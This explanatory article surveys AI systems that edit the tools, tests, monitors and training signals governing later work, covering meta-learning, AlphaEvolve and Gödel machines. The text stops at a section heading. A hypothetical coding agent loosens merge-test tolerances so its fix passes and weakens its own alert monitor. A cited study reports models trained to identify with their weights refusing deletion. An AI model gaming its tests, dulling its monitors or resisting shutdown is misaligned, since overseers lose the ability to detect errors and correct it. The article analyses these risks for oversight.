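# AI systems that help build the procedures governing their own later work

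## What it means for an AI system to build its own procedures

An AI system builds its own procedures when it writes or changes the tools, tests, instructions, graders or monitors that shape later work, whether that work is done by the system itself, by other copies of the same model, or by the models that replace it. Most such changes are ordinary engineering. Companies now run language models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using software tools, and an agent that works in a large codebase will eventually change a file that governs agents. The important questions for oversight are which of these files it changes and who reviews each change before it takes effect.

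### Weights, scaffold and two kinds of procedure

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces and that stay the same until someone trains the model further. On its own, a language model only turns input text into output text. To make an agent of it, engineers surround it with a scaffold (some papers say "harness"): the software that supplies its instructions, stores its memory, connects it to tools and determines which step comes next. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the pair as

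A = (θ, Σ)

where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. They split the scaffold further into Σ = (p, m, T, g), for prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as routing, scheduling and safety constraints.

They deliberately leave the passing state of a task out of A. An agent's half-finished plans and the text of its current conversation affect what it does in the next minute, but they usually vanish when the task ends. A change counts as self-improvement in their sense only if it grows out of the agent's own running and then lasts. Slightly simplified, their formula is

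Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁…Aₜ, Eₜ)

Here Eₜ is whatever the agent produced by running (logs, critiques, test results, proposed edits), and U is the rule that turns this material into a lasting change. The formula includes the earlier versions A₁…Aₜ, which allows a return to an older one if an update goes wrong.

U is the central part of an improvement procedure, the process that proposes, tests and selects changes to a system. Such a procedure needs an evaluator to score proposed changes. The evaluator can be a test suite, a model acting as judge, or a person. Often there is also a validation gate, a rule that accepts a change only if it passes stated checks. If a change fails, the incumbent (the version now running) stays in place. Some procedures also keep an archive of earlier versions and their scores, so that the search can branch off from one of them.

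A control procedure is a test, grader, monitor, permission or approval rule that limits or evaluates what a system does. Some control procedures are inside the scaffold, like the safety constraints in g. Others belong to another team's software and are not part of A, although they govern everything A does. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a framework for robot learning, makes a related distinction between the parts a robot uses to carry out a task and the procedures that run only while someone or something is improving the robot. This distinction is useful well beyond robotics, because a system can leave its own parts untouched and still change the procedures others will use to judge it.

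### One coding agent, five changes

A coding agent at a software company might be asked to fix a billing program that rounds some invoices wrongly. It finds the faulty line and corrects it. The fix reaches customers and anyone who later builds on that code, but it changes neither θ nor Σ, so the same agent picks up the next task. If the code under repair is the agent's own scaffold, however, an ordinary bug fix is also a self-edit, which is why researchers who study self-improvement like to work with coding agents.

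Before it finishes, the agent writes a note for tomorrow's session that the rounding test fails at random about one time in ten and should be rerun before investigating. This changes the memory m. Every later session that loads the note starts from that advice, and so does every other agent on the team if they share the file. The advice saves an hour a week if it is right, but if the test was failing for a real reason, each reader of the note will ignore a genuine warning. A person can at least open the file and read it. Ren and colleagues count this among the advantages of scaffold changes, which are also typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to weights.

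Next, the agent edits the tests that code must pass before it joins the main version of the program. This edit affects more work than the note does, because the tests apply to every later change, whether or not the agent or person making it has read the note. Adding a case that would have caught the rounding bug improves the tests. The agent could instead widen the permitted error from one cent to ten so that its own fix passes, which would raise the pass rate but make the tests worse. This is a small instance of objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The two edits look the same on a dashboard because all the tests pass in both cases.

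The agent then edits its own monitor, a program that alerts an engineer whenever the agent tries to open a directory outside its permissions. Most of the recent alerts were noise from a misconfigured path, so the agent changes the rule to send an alert after five attempts instead of one. This gives later agents no new abilities, but it changes what the engineers find out. If the edit was a mistake, it also stops the alerts that would have exposed it, so the company cannot count on later results to reveal the problem. Somebody has to examine the edit itself, preferably before it takes effect.

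In the evening the agent grades ten thousand worked solutions, and the company trains its next model on those with the highest grades. The agent hasn't edited any of its own parts, and Ren and colleagues describe this as an indirect route to self-improvement, in which the agent's behaviour supplies the learning signal and a separate training process uses it to set the weights. Of the five changes, this one has the widest reach, because the new θ will run in every copy of the successor and on every task. Nobody can tell from the weights, as they could from a note, which grades produced which habit. If the agent gave high grades to solutions that hide errors, the successor may hide errors too, and may grade solutions the same way.

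The notation does not capture these differences very well. The note is a change to A, and so are the successor's weights if the successor counts as the next A. The formula omits the merge tests and the alert rule, which belong to the company, although changes to them are among the edits an overseer would most want to know about.

### Who proposes, evaluates, approves and deploys

Any of these changes involves four roles: someone or something proposes it, evaluates it, approves it and deploys it. Evaluation produces a score or verdict, while approval commits the organisation to act on it, and a maintainer can refuse a change that passes every test. Deployment is a separate role because an approved change has no effect until someone installs it, and because an agent with the credentials to install software may be able to skip approval. Some formal work makes fewer distinctions. *The Self-Improvement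 Problem* (2026), for instance, models only a mechanism that proposes updates and a gate that accepts or rejects them.

People can keep a role in two ways: by acting in person each time, or by writing a rule in advance and letting the rule run. A coding-agent system called ELITE, which Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, introduced, shows how far the latter can go. Its weights stay fixed and only the scaffold changes, so Aₜ = (θ, Σₜ). Each round runs as follows:

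1. The agent reads its own source code and a short history of past edits, and drafts several ideas for improvement.
2. It implements each idea separately, always starting from the same parent version.
3. Fixed scripts throw out any version that does not compile, lacks a required interface or strays outside the files it may change.
4. The agent compares the survivors, works out which of their mechanisms fit together, and rewrites the compatible ones as a single new version.
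5. A stricter set of scripts tests whether the new version can call its tools and complete its main sequence of steps. If it passes, it becomes the agent. If it fails, the incumbent stays.

The agent here proposes every change and does most of the judging. Scripts approve the changes and deployment is automatic, so the procedure requires no human decision within a round. The designers control the process through the scripts and the limits on what the agent may edit, both of which they set before the first round. The scripts' validity checks affect the results, since the agent's performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed them. But the checks establish only that a new version runs, and don't measure whether it is more capable or safer.

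If people's role depends on a rule, changing the rule can therefore remove that role. If the ELITE agent could rewrite its own acceptance scripts, its designers would no longer control approval, even though no one had decided to give up that role.

AI systems can build their own procedures to different degrees. In supervised meta-learning, at one end of the scale, a system searches for better ways to learn, while people set the outer objective, the data and the rule for accepting changes. Further along is self-modification, in which a system changes parts of itself that persist and affect its later behaviour, possibly including its improvement procedure. Recursive self-improvement is repeated self-modification in which each round can make the next one more effective.

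*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) distinguishes self-evolution from recursive self-improvement. In self-evolution, a fixed updater U₀ uses experience to turn the agent Aₖ into Aₖ₊₁. In recursive self-improvement, a further procedure Γ refines the updater itself, from Uₖ₋₁ to Uₖ. Γ may also be either fixed or open to revision, so the practical question about any system is which part no round can alter. *Who Improves the Robot?* adds that using an improvement mechanism, however often, does not change it unless the system alters something like its objective, update rule or selection criterion and keeps the alteration for later rounds.

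The roles and the editable parts vary independently, so a single number cannot describe a system's position. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) accordingly sorts the research along the two dimensions in its title. Suppose one version of the coding agent may rewrite its notes without review but may change nothing else. A second version may propose edits to its tests, its monitor and its own improvement procedure, but a maintainer must approve and install each edit. The first version has more freedom, but the second has a far larger reachable set, meaning all the versions it could arrive at under its own rules for changing itself. It would be hard to say which is "more self-modifying", and the answer hardly matters to a reviewer. The first version requires an occasional look at a file, while the second requires a maintainer who understands what each edit to a monitor will do and has time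 to think about it.

### The five-level scheme

The best-known scale of this kind appeared on September 10, 2026, in a paper called "The Last AI Built by Humans". Its 35 Chinese authors include researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, part of their interest lies in the rising cost of developing advanced models, which self-improvement might bring down. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) gives the levels as follows:

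| Level | What the AI takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Diagnosing its own weak spots and deciding how to fix them |
| 3 and 4 | Decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after deployment |
| 5 | Redesigning the improvement process itself |

The researchers sorted 491 earlier papers by level and put about three quarters of them (75.4%) in the bottom two. Only about 29 papers (5.9%) belonged at Level 5. Papers are classified by the kind of change they attempt, so the Level 5 share doesn't show that sustained gains from one model generation to the next have been achieved. Those gains remain an open problem. The paper describes coding as the clearest route to higher levels because tests give immediate feedback on a software change, while feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive.

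The ladder ranks systems mainly by how much of the improvement process the AI directs, and it covers the other roles much less. The Rundown AI notes that even at Level 5, people may still set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases. A Level 5 system under those conditions could well be easier to oversee than a Level 2 system that fixes a "weak spot" by loosening its own merge tests.

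Level numbers also mean different things in different papers. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, defines its own five levels for AI's part in research and development. At the top level, the AI chooses research objectives and coordinates the work without routine human direction, which is different from redesigning an improvement process. Core contributors to the project rated their own use of AI task by task. Only one of their 99 ratings was Level 5, and the level assigned to each task ranged from 2 to 4. They concluded that autonomy is better described for each task than for a whole workflow. The same applies to the coding agent above, which might need no approval for its notes but a great deal for its alert rules.

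### From Good's machine to AI research

The idea predates any system that could act on it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted by the software vendor CleverThis). Good was thus already concerned about control, and his condition relied on the machine itself to supply the control procedure.

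An early, modest example is Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which in the early 1980s stored its own rules of thumb as objects that it could generate, test and modify. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also co-wrote the survey by Ren and colleagues, objected in 1987 that the program's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. In terms of the four roles, EURISKO proposed changes and its user did much of the evaluating.

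The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2001 and 2007 about a "seed AI", a modest initial system that would improve itself. In his sense, self-improvement is recursive only when a system gets better at finding and making improvements. An agent that just fixes bugs faster has improved at its task but has not increased its capacity to improve.

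Current usage of "recursive self-improvement" has moved from the single program to the research process around it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI system that designs and creates a better one, which then does the same. He adds that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recent models became good enough at programming, mathematics and long stretches of work to make it plausible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the term to a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, a point the company says it has not reached. By that standard, none of the coding agent's five changes qualifies, since people assigned the work and people will train the successor. This definition is useful for forecasting but less so for someone deciding today whether to let an agent edit an alert rule, because the decisions that matter to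 that person come well before full autonomy.

### What the "self" is

If recursive self-improvement now means a research process in which AI takes part, what is improving itself? Salvaggio (2026) raised this question in November in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He argues that each improvement loop depends on an automated signal that replaces human judgement on a particular task, and that a model cannot at present generate equally good signals across the different layers of its own architecture. Signals are clear for code, which a program can check, but not for the choice of a research question. As an objection to the term, the argument is that "self" suggests one thing getting better as a whole, when what exists is a collection of substitutes for human judgement, some good and some poor.

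According to a footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is purely structural. It means only that the process feeds back into itself, so one could equally say "recursive auto-improvement". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a compatible point about I. J. Good, whose idea concerned feedback in the development of technology and did not require one program to rewrite its own code. The loop may run through many agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computers. It is recursive because the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

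This reply justifies the term, but accepting it means granting most of what Salvaggio was asking for. If the self is the whole arrangement, calling it self-improving doesn't specify which part changed or who accepted the change, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* itself insists that the degree and location of human involvement must be specified. In the coding example, "self" could refer to several different things. The note affects whichever running agents load it, the merge tests affect every copy that submits code, and the grades affect the successor, which has different weights and may share only a product name with the grader.

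A model may also have some notion of its own about what it is. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to give one of five answers to what "I" refers to: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The training examples covered only what the model is and what would end it, and contained no wishes or instructions to resist anything. In written scenarios, models trained to identify with their weights refused a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models trained to identify with the running instance refused a proposal to end that instance 52 points more often. Resistance to other changes mostly did not rise, and in many cases it fell.

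Before the training, the models judged an identical deployment to be themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. After it, the weights group did so in 70%. The same group approved its own shutdown and deletion 74% of the time when an identical copy would take over the work, but only 18% of the time when an unrelated model would. When Hao and Ho gave such models control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

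The models made these choices in short written scenarios, after experimenters had deliberately trained them to hold a view of themselves, so the results are not evidence that an ordinary coding agent grades training data to perpetuate itself. They do show that a few plain statements about identity can change which interventions a model accepts, even when nobody intended that effect. A company that uses a model to grade its successor's training data therefore has some reason to check whether the grades favour answers that resemble the grader's own.

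Different kinds of evidence address different questions about what happens when AI systems build procedures. Meta-learning experiments measure how much a system can improve while people hold the objective fixed. Theorems give exact results about idealised machines, such as the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds are working examples, mostly scored on programming benchmarks. A smaller group of experiments tracks safety behaviour over repeated rounds of self-editing. Other experiments test whether models can help supervise other models, including more capable ones. Company records and incident reports are the best available evidence of real practice, such as how much code AI now writes inside the laboratories, though the companies choose most of what they publish. Laws and company policies set out who is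 supposed to approve a change, but it is usually harder to document whether anyone with the time and knowledge to refuse the change actually examined it.

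## Meta-learning experiments, where people fix the outer objective

In almost all meta-learning experiments, a learner practises on many tasks while an automated process adjusts how it learns, and people decide in advance what counts as doing well. The experiments therefore measure how much of a learning method a machine can find when it cannot change the goal.

### Two nested loops

The inner loop trains a learner on one task. The outer loop measures how well that training went across many tasks, then changes something the inner loop depends on. In Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, a method usually shortened to MAML, the outer loop changes the weights from which each learner starts:

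Inner update: θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Outer objective: choose θ to minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

Outer update: θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

Lᵢ is the error on task i, ∇ is the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest), and α and β are step sizes. The outer objective scores the weights after the inner step. Finn and colleagues compute that score on fresh examples from each task, so the outer loop uses the inner loop's test error as its training error.

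A made-up case with a single weight θ shows the effect. Task 1 has the error θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Task 2 has the error 4(θ − 5)², which is lowest at θ = 5 and rises four times as steeply from its minimum. Let α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, with a starting weight of θ = 3.

1. On task 1 the gradient is 6, so the inner step gives θ′₁ = 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The error falls from 9 to 5.76.
2. On task 2 the gradient is −16, so θ′₂ = 3 + 1.6 = 4.6. The error falls from 16 to 0.64.
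3. Moving the start by one unit would move θ′₁ by 0.8 but θ′₂ by only 0.2. The outer gradient is therefore (4.8 × 0.8) + (−3.2 × 0.2) = 3.2.
4. The outer update gives θ = 3 − 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.4. From there, one inner step on each task leaves a total error of 3.33, compared with 6.40 before.

Ordinary training on both tasks at once would have moved the weight the other way, towards 4, which minimises the total error before any inner step. MAML moves it towards 1, because a single step nearly solves the steep task, so the starting weight can be closer to the shallow task's solution. Before adaptation, the total error is 65 at 1 and 20 at 4. After one inner step on each task, it is 3.2 at 1 and 10.4 at 4. A reviewer who compared the two starting weights without running the inner loop would reject the better one.

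In MAML, the system learns very little of its own learning procedure. Both loops use gradient descent, and people choose the tasks, the error measure, the outer step size β and when to stop. They can either set the inner step size α or let the system learn it.

### Labels and control

"Supervised" usually describes learning from labelled examples, and supervised meta-learning in that sense means practising on many labelled tasks. In an example from Finn and colleagues, a system learns to recognise a Segway from one or a few pictures after practising on other kinds of object. "Supervised" can also mean that people control the outer loop, which is the sense that matters for oversight.

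A system can have one kind of supervision without the other. Finn and colleagues also applied MAML to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, without being given correct answers. Those experiments had no labels, yet people controlled the outer loop as fully as before. Conversely, a system could learn from millions of labelled pictures while rewriting the formula that scores its own learning. That system would be supervised in the textbook sense, but it would have no supervision that a reviewer could rely on.

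### Learning the update rule itself

Learned optimisers go further than MAML by replacing the inner update rule. A small neural network takes in the gradients and outputs the change to make to each weight, and the outer loop trains that network on practice problems.

For some years, training learned optimisers took too much computing to be practical. *Celo2* (2026) reports that VeLO, the leading learned optimiser of 2022, took 4,000 TPU-months to train (a TPU is Google's own AI chip). The Celo2 optimiser took orders of magnitude less, outperformed VeLO on large tasks and generalised to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes optimisers trained on four simple image tasks for a one-layer network only 32 units wide. The best one still beat a well-tuned AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimiser, and rivalled the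 newer Muon at training language models.

The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) was trained on classification runs of 160 steps. It then updated 85.1 million parameters of the language model BERT-Base, about 10,000 times as many as the largest model it was trained on had. It matched Adam, AdamW's predecessor, though Adam still updated the input embeddings and the output layer. The outer objective had not covered language, so researchers had to test the optimiser on a language model to learn that it worked there.

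### Reinforcement-learning rules found by machine

Update rules in reinforcement learning are harder to design than ordinary optimisers, because a rule must determine what the agent predicts as well as how it learns from its errors. Most human-designed rules have the agent estimate its future reward, called value. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) used the outer loop to determine both what the agent predicts and how it learns, and the system found its own alternative to value. The rule was trained only on toy environments, but it achieved what they called "non-trivial performance" on Atari games.

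A larger Google DeepMind project, published in *Nature* in 2025, produced a rule called DiscoRL. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe the process in roughly these steps:

1. Each agent outputs a policy (its probabilities for each action) and some extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
2. A separate neural network, the meta-network, defines the loss that the agent must reduce. It starts with random weights, so at first it is a random learning rule.
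3. A large population of agents learns under this shared rule, each in its own environment.
4. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have made them perform better.
5. When discovery ends, researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

If η stands for the weights of the meta-network and J for the reward that agents earn, the two loops become

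Inner update: θ′ = θ − α∇_θ L_η(θ)

Outer update: η ← η + β∇_η J(θ′)

In MAML people wrote L, and the system learned a starting point. Here the system learns L itself, and people write only J.

Oh and colleagues trained one version of the DiscoRL rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it without further adjustment on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to make Disco103, and tested both versions on three unfamiliar games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on a number of these benchmarks, and it improved as the number and variety of training environments grew. When the researchers studied the network afterwards, they found that some of the unassigned predictions anticipated large rewards and how uncertain the agent's own policy would become.

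*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores running for 60 hours, and that Disco57 reached its best rule after about 600 million steps per game, or some 34 billion in all. Gaspard also ran the released Disco103 on a small budget, with compact agents and four million steps on each of six human-designed tasks, and compared it with DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm. Disco103 scored higher on two Atari games, Qbert (874 points to 409) and Seaquest (441 to 389), and lower on the other four tasks. On Breakout it averaged 1.55 points, compared with 1.42 for a meta-network with random weights and 9.18 for DQN. These results don't contradict the original evaluation, which gave each agent images, a bigger network and 200 million steps, but they do mean that a rule's performance on one budget doesn't reliably predict its performance on another.

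Gaspard's own experiment also automated part of the data creation. It used sixteen environments made from random neural networks instead of human-designed games. A rule trained on them beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, but stayed below DQN on all six human-designed tasks. Its results were also erratic. On Space Invaders, three agents came close to DQN's average, while two did worse than agents using the untrained rule. People still had a large part in choosing the data, since Gaspard designed the generator and kept only environments on which a variant of DQN could learn something useful.

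### Language models that write the rules

Several projects in 2026 replaced the meta-network with readable code. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes complete update rules as programs, and the system selects among them by their performance across environments. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) first edit single components, then change several together. Because a candidate's score can depend heavily on random seeds, they give most candidates a short training run and reserve longer, repeated runs for the promising ones.

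The POISE system in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) uses language-model agents to search for better reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models. The algorithms it finds could improve the training of models like the ones running the search. It is hard to say whether a learning rule works better as code or as a neural network. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), Goldie, Wang and colleagues wrote that there had been a "severe lack of comparison" between methods before their study.

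### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that runs on Gemini models, has changed code used in training Gemini. According to the *AlphaEvolve* paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a user supplies a working program, marks the blocks the system may edit, and writes a function that scores each version. Gemini models then propose edits, the scoring function runs each edited program, and a database stores the programs with their scores. Later prompts include earlier programs from the database, so good ideas can accumulate.

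One of the programs was a kernel, a low-level routine that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. To run quickly, it has to cut large matrices into tiles that suit the chip, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the input. Engineers had written the rules for choosing tile sizes by hand. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, and each candidate's score was the kernel's running time on real TPUs. AlphaEvolve could change the tiling but not the mathematical operation, so the kernel's results stayed correct whatever rule it proposed. Novikov and colleagues collected input shapes from real users of the kernel, used half for the search, and kept the other half to test whether the new rule generalized.

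The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of that time. The optimization took days of automated experiments, whereas engineers had previously needed months. Faster training helps produce the next Gemini, and AlphaEvolve performs better with stronger models, so the speedup can indirectly improve AlphaEvolve. But a 1% saving contributes only modestly to this, and a faster kernel does not help Gemini write better scoring functions.

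Two other projects relied more on people to check the results. AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel by 32% by editing compiler-generated code that engineers rarely touch. The search tested candidates on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, and chip designers validated the change. Google's tools for later stages of chip design independently found the same simplification.

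By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of the system for Google Cloud customers, and general release followed in July 2026. The payments company Klarna, one of those customers, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

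People set the scoring function in all of these experiments, but the system can revise some of the search. AlphaEvolve can write and evolve the instructions that go into its own prompts, which it keeps in a separate database. When Novikov and colleagues turned this feature off in one set of experiments, results got worse. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a program is simple. The evaluation then includes a model's judgement, though the user decides whether to use it.

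### When the learner changes its own update rule

The systems above keep the learner separate from whatever adjusts it. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to remove that separation. Their network can change all its own weights, including the ones that produce the changes. Slightly simplified, each layer updates its weight matrix W by

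Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + rate × (new value − old value) ⊗ key

The rate, both values and the key come from Wₜ₋₁. The key determines which part of the matrix to change, and ⊗ spreads the change over the matrix. Changing W also changes how the network computes its next change. In principle, it can learn, learn how to learn, and so on, without a separate network for each level.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber still needed a way to favour good changes over bad ones. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, keeps a pool of versions of the network and picks one to run, with better performers more likely to be chosen. That version modifies itself while it acts, and the method adds the result to the pool. They designed the form of the update that the network applies to itself, but no separate optimiser adjusts the weights.

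The tests were very small. In one, a randomly initialised network had to choose between two levers, one of which always gave a reward, and it found the right lever after about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection. Simple hill climbing, which adds random noise and keeps the changes that help, did equally well. The self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing on a pole-balancing task, which suggests that selection had also favoured networks that were better at modifying themselves. When the experimenters swapped the two levers at random intervals, the network adapted only if it received the reward as an input.

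Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their selection rule is itself a minimal meta-optimiser. For oversight, it makes sense to treat the rule as one because it still determines which versions get computing time. People also chose the tasks and the reward. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design in which the improvement procedure is likewise editable while the evaluation stays fixed.

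| | MAML | Learned optimisers | DiscoRL | AlphaEvolve on the Gemini kernel | Fitness monotonic execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system learns** | Starting weights | Network that turns gradients into weight changes | Network that defines the agent's loss | Code that chooses tile sizes | All weights, including those that produce weight changes |
| **Outer objective** | Low error after the inner step | Low loss on practice problems | High reward | Short running time | High average reward |
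| **Data** | Tasks that people choose | Mostly small image tasks | 57 or 103 games | Input shapes from real users | Lever and pole-balancing tasks |
| **Update rule** | Gradient descent in both loops | Learned inside, hand-designed outside | Learned inside, hand-designed outside | Edits by a language model | The network's own |
| **Evaluator** | Error on fresh examples | Measured loss | Estimated agent performance | Timing on real chips | Reward from the task |
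| **Acceptance rule** | Every outer step takes effect | Every outer step takes effect | Every outer step takes effect, then people freeze the rule | Scores guide the search and Google deploys the result | No version fails outright, but better ones run more |

The word "fixed" in the table needs a qualification, because freezing a system's weights doesn't necessarily freeze the way it learns. Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove that a large enough network with fixed weights and a changeable memory can reproduce anything a self-rewriting network does, by storing the other network's weights in its memory and updating them there. A reviewer who watches only the weights could therefore miss a change of learning rule.

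### What a fixed outer loop guarantees

Human control of the outer objective reduces some risks, though it may not make the whole process safe. DiscoRL can't drop reward as its objective, and AlphaEvolve can't change how kernel speed is measured unless someone puts the timing code inside an editable block. If people dislike the result, they can change the objective and run the search again, or decline to deploy what it found.

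A fixed outer objective covers only the measures and tasks that people thought to include. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 with a partner that was also learning, a situation absent from its training. After a short period of training in a navigation task, the team's score had risen by 1.066. When Luo and Li then paired the trained agent with the partner as it had been before training, the score was 0.119 lower than at the start. The agent had become slightly worse, but the team score did not show this because the partner's learning had compensated for it.

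This is a weakness of the measurement as much as of the learned rule. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams, in the same navigation task. In a cooperative cooking game, MAPPO agents scored 18.49 with their usual partners and 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, while agents trained by Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. The MAPPO agents had adapted too closely to their usual partners, more so than the Disco103 agents. Since human-designed rules can also generalise poorly, the case for caution about learned rules rests more on how much a person can find out about a rule before using it.

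How easily people can inspect an update rule depends heavily on its form. An engineer can read a hand-designed rule and see which quantities it depends on. DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, and even its designers had to run experiments to discover what some of its predictions meant. Kirsch and Schmidhuber warn that when learning algorithms are themselves learned, the learning becomes harder to interpret and to monitor for biases picked up from data. For Google's data-centre scheduler, Novikov and colleagues preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning partly because it produced a few lines of code that engineers could read, debug and predict. That code also performed better. But code can still be hard to judge. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs.

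The choice of objective matters most when the search designs a control procedure. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve the design of a misuse monitor, a small model that takes in Gemini's internal activations and flags requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave AlphaEvolve an existing design to start from and a score that combined false alarms with missed attacks. One of the designs it found outperformed their other baselines.

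That score reflects a policy decision about how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Giving false alarms more weight produces a monitor that flags fewer legitimate security researchers but misses more attackers, and AlphaEvolve will optimize for whichever balance the score sets. The team ran the search early in the project, with somewhat different weights from those they later used to judge the monitors. They also report that their techniques overall do little against adaptive attackers, who keep changing their requests until one gets through. A fixed set of test prompts cannot simulate this behavior.

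## What theorems say about systems that change themselves

In the meta-learning experiments, people controlled the outer objective and usually the rule for accepting changes. Theorists have studied idealised agents that can rewrite any part of themselves, including that rule. The theorists' results are exact, but each depends on assumptions about what the agent can prove, predict or reach, and some of these assumptions are much less realistic than others.

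### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the initial program interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for possible rewrites and for proofs that they are useful. The designer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each instruction uses, what is known about the environment, the program's initial code, and a utility function u, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

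The machine runs a rewrite only if the searcher has proved a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

The right-hand side of the inequality includes more than the value of the present code, because the machine may find a better rewrite if it keeps searching. Suppose the present code would earn 100 units of reward, a rewrite would earn 110, and another hour of searching would turn up a rewrite worth 130. Waiting is then worth almost 130, so the inequality is false and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. The machine therefore passes over the first rewrite, even though that rewrite would improve on the present code.

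This is essentially the whole proof of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem that whenever the machine switches to new code, switching is worth more than waiting for any alternative its searcher would have produced. The value of switching also counts everything the new code will later do, including its own rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no separate level to check the checker, and no further level above that.

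The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. For the result to be useful, they also have to be true. A consistent set of axioms can include "this sensor never fails", and a machine that started from those axioms could prove that a rewrite is worth making even though it would do harm when the sensor breaks.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever change. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. This seems too strong, since engineers routinely adopt changes that tested well without proving that they are improvements.

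Finding a proof may also take far too long. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, giving each one time in proportion to its prior probability. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the search may take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program directly. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in order because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine may also rewrite its searcher to be faster, and he expects some speed-ups to have easy proofs, but the slow initial searcher has to find the first one.

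A Gödel machine proposes, evaluates, approves and deploys its own changes. People control it only through the axioms and utility function they write before it starts. It can replace even the utility function, but only with one that is provably better by the old one's standard. In an environment where the best policy is to press a lever as fast as possible forever, it might delete its own proof searcher to save time. Later systems with similar names, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, accept changes based on test scores instead of proofs.

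### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

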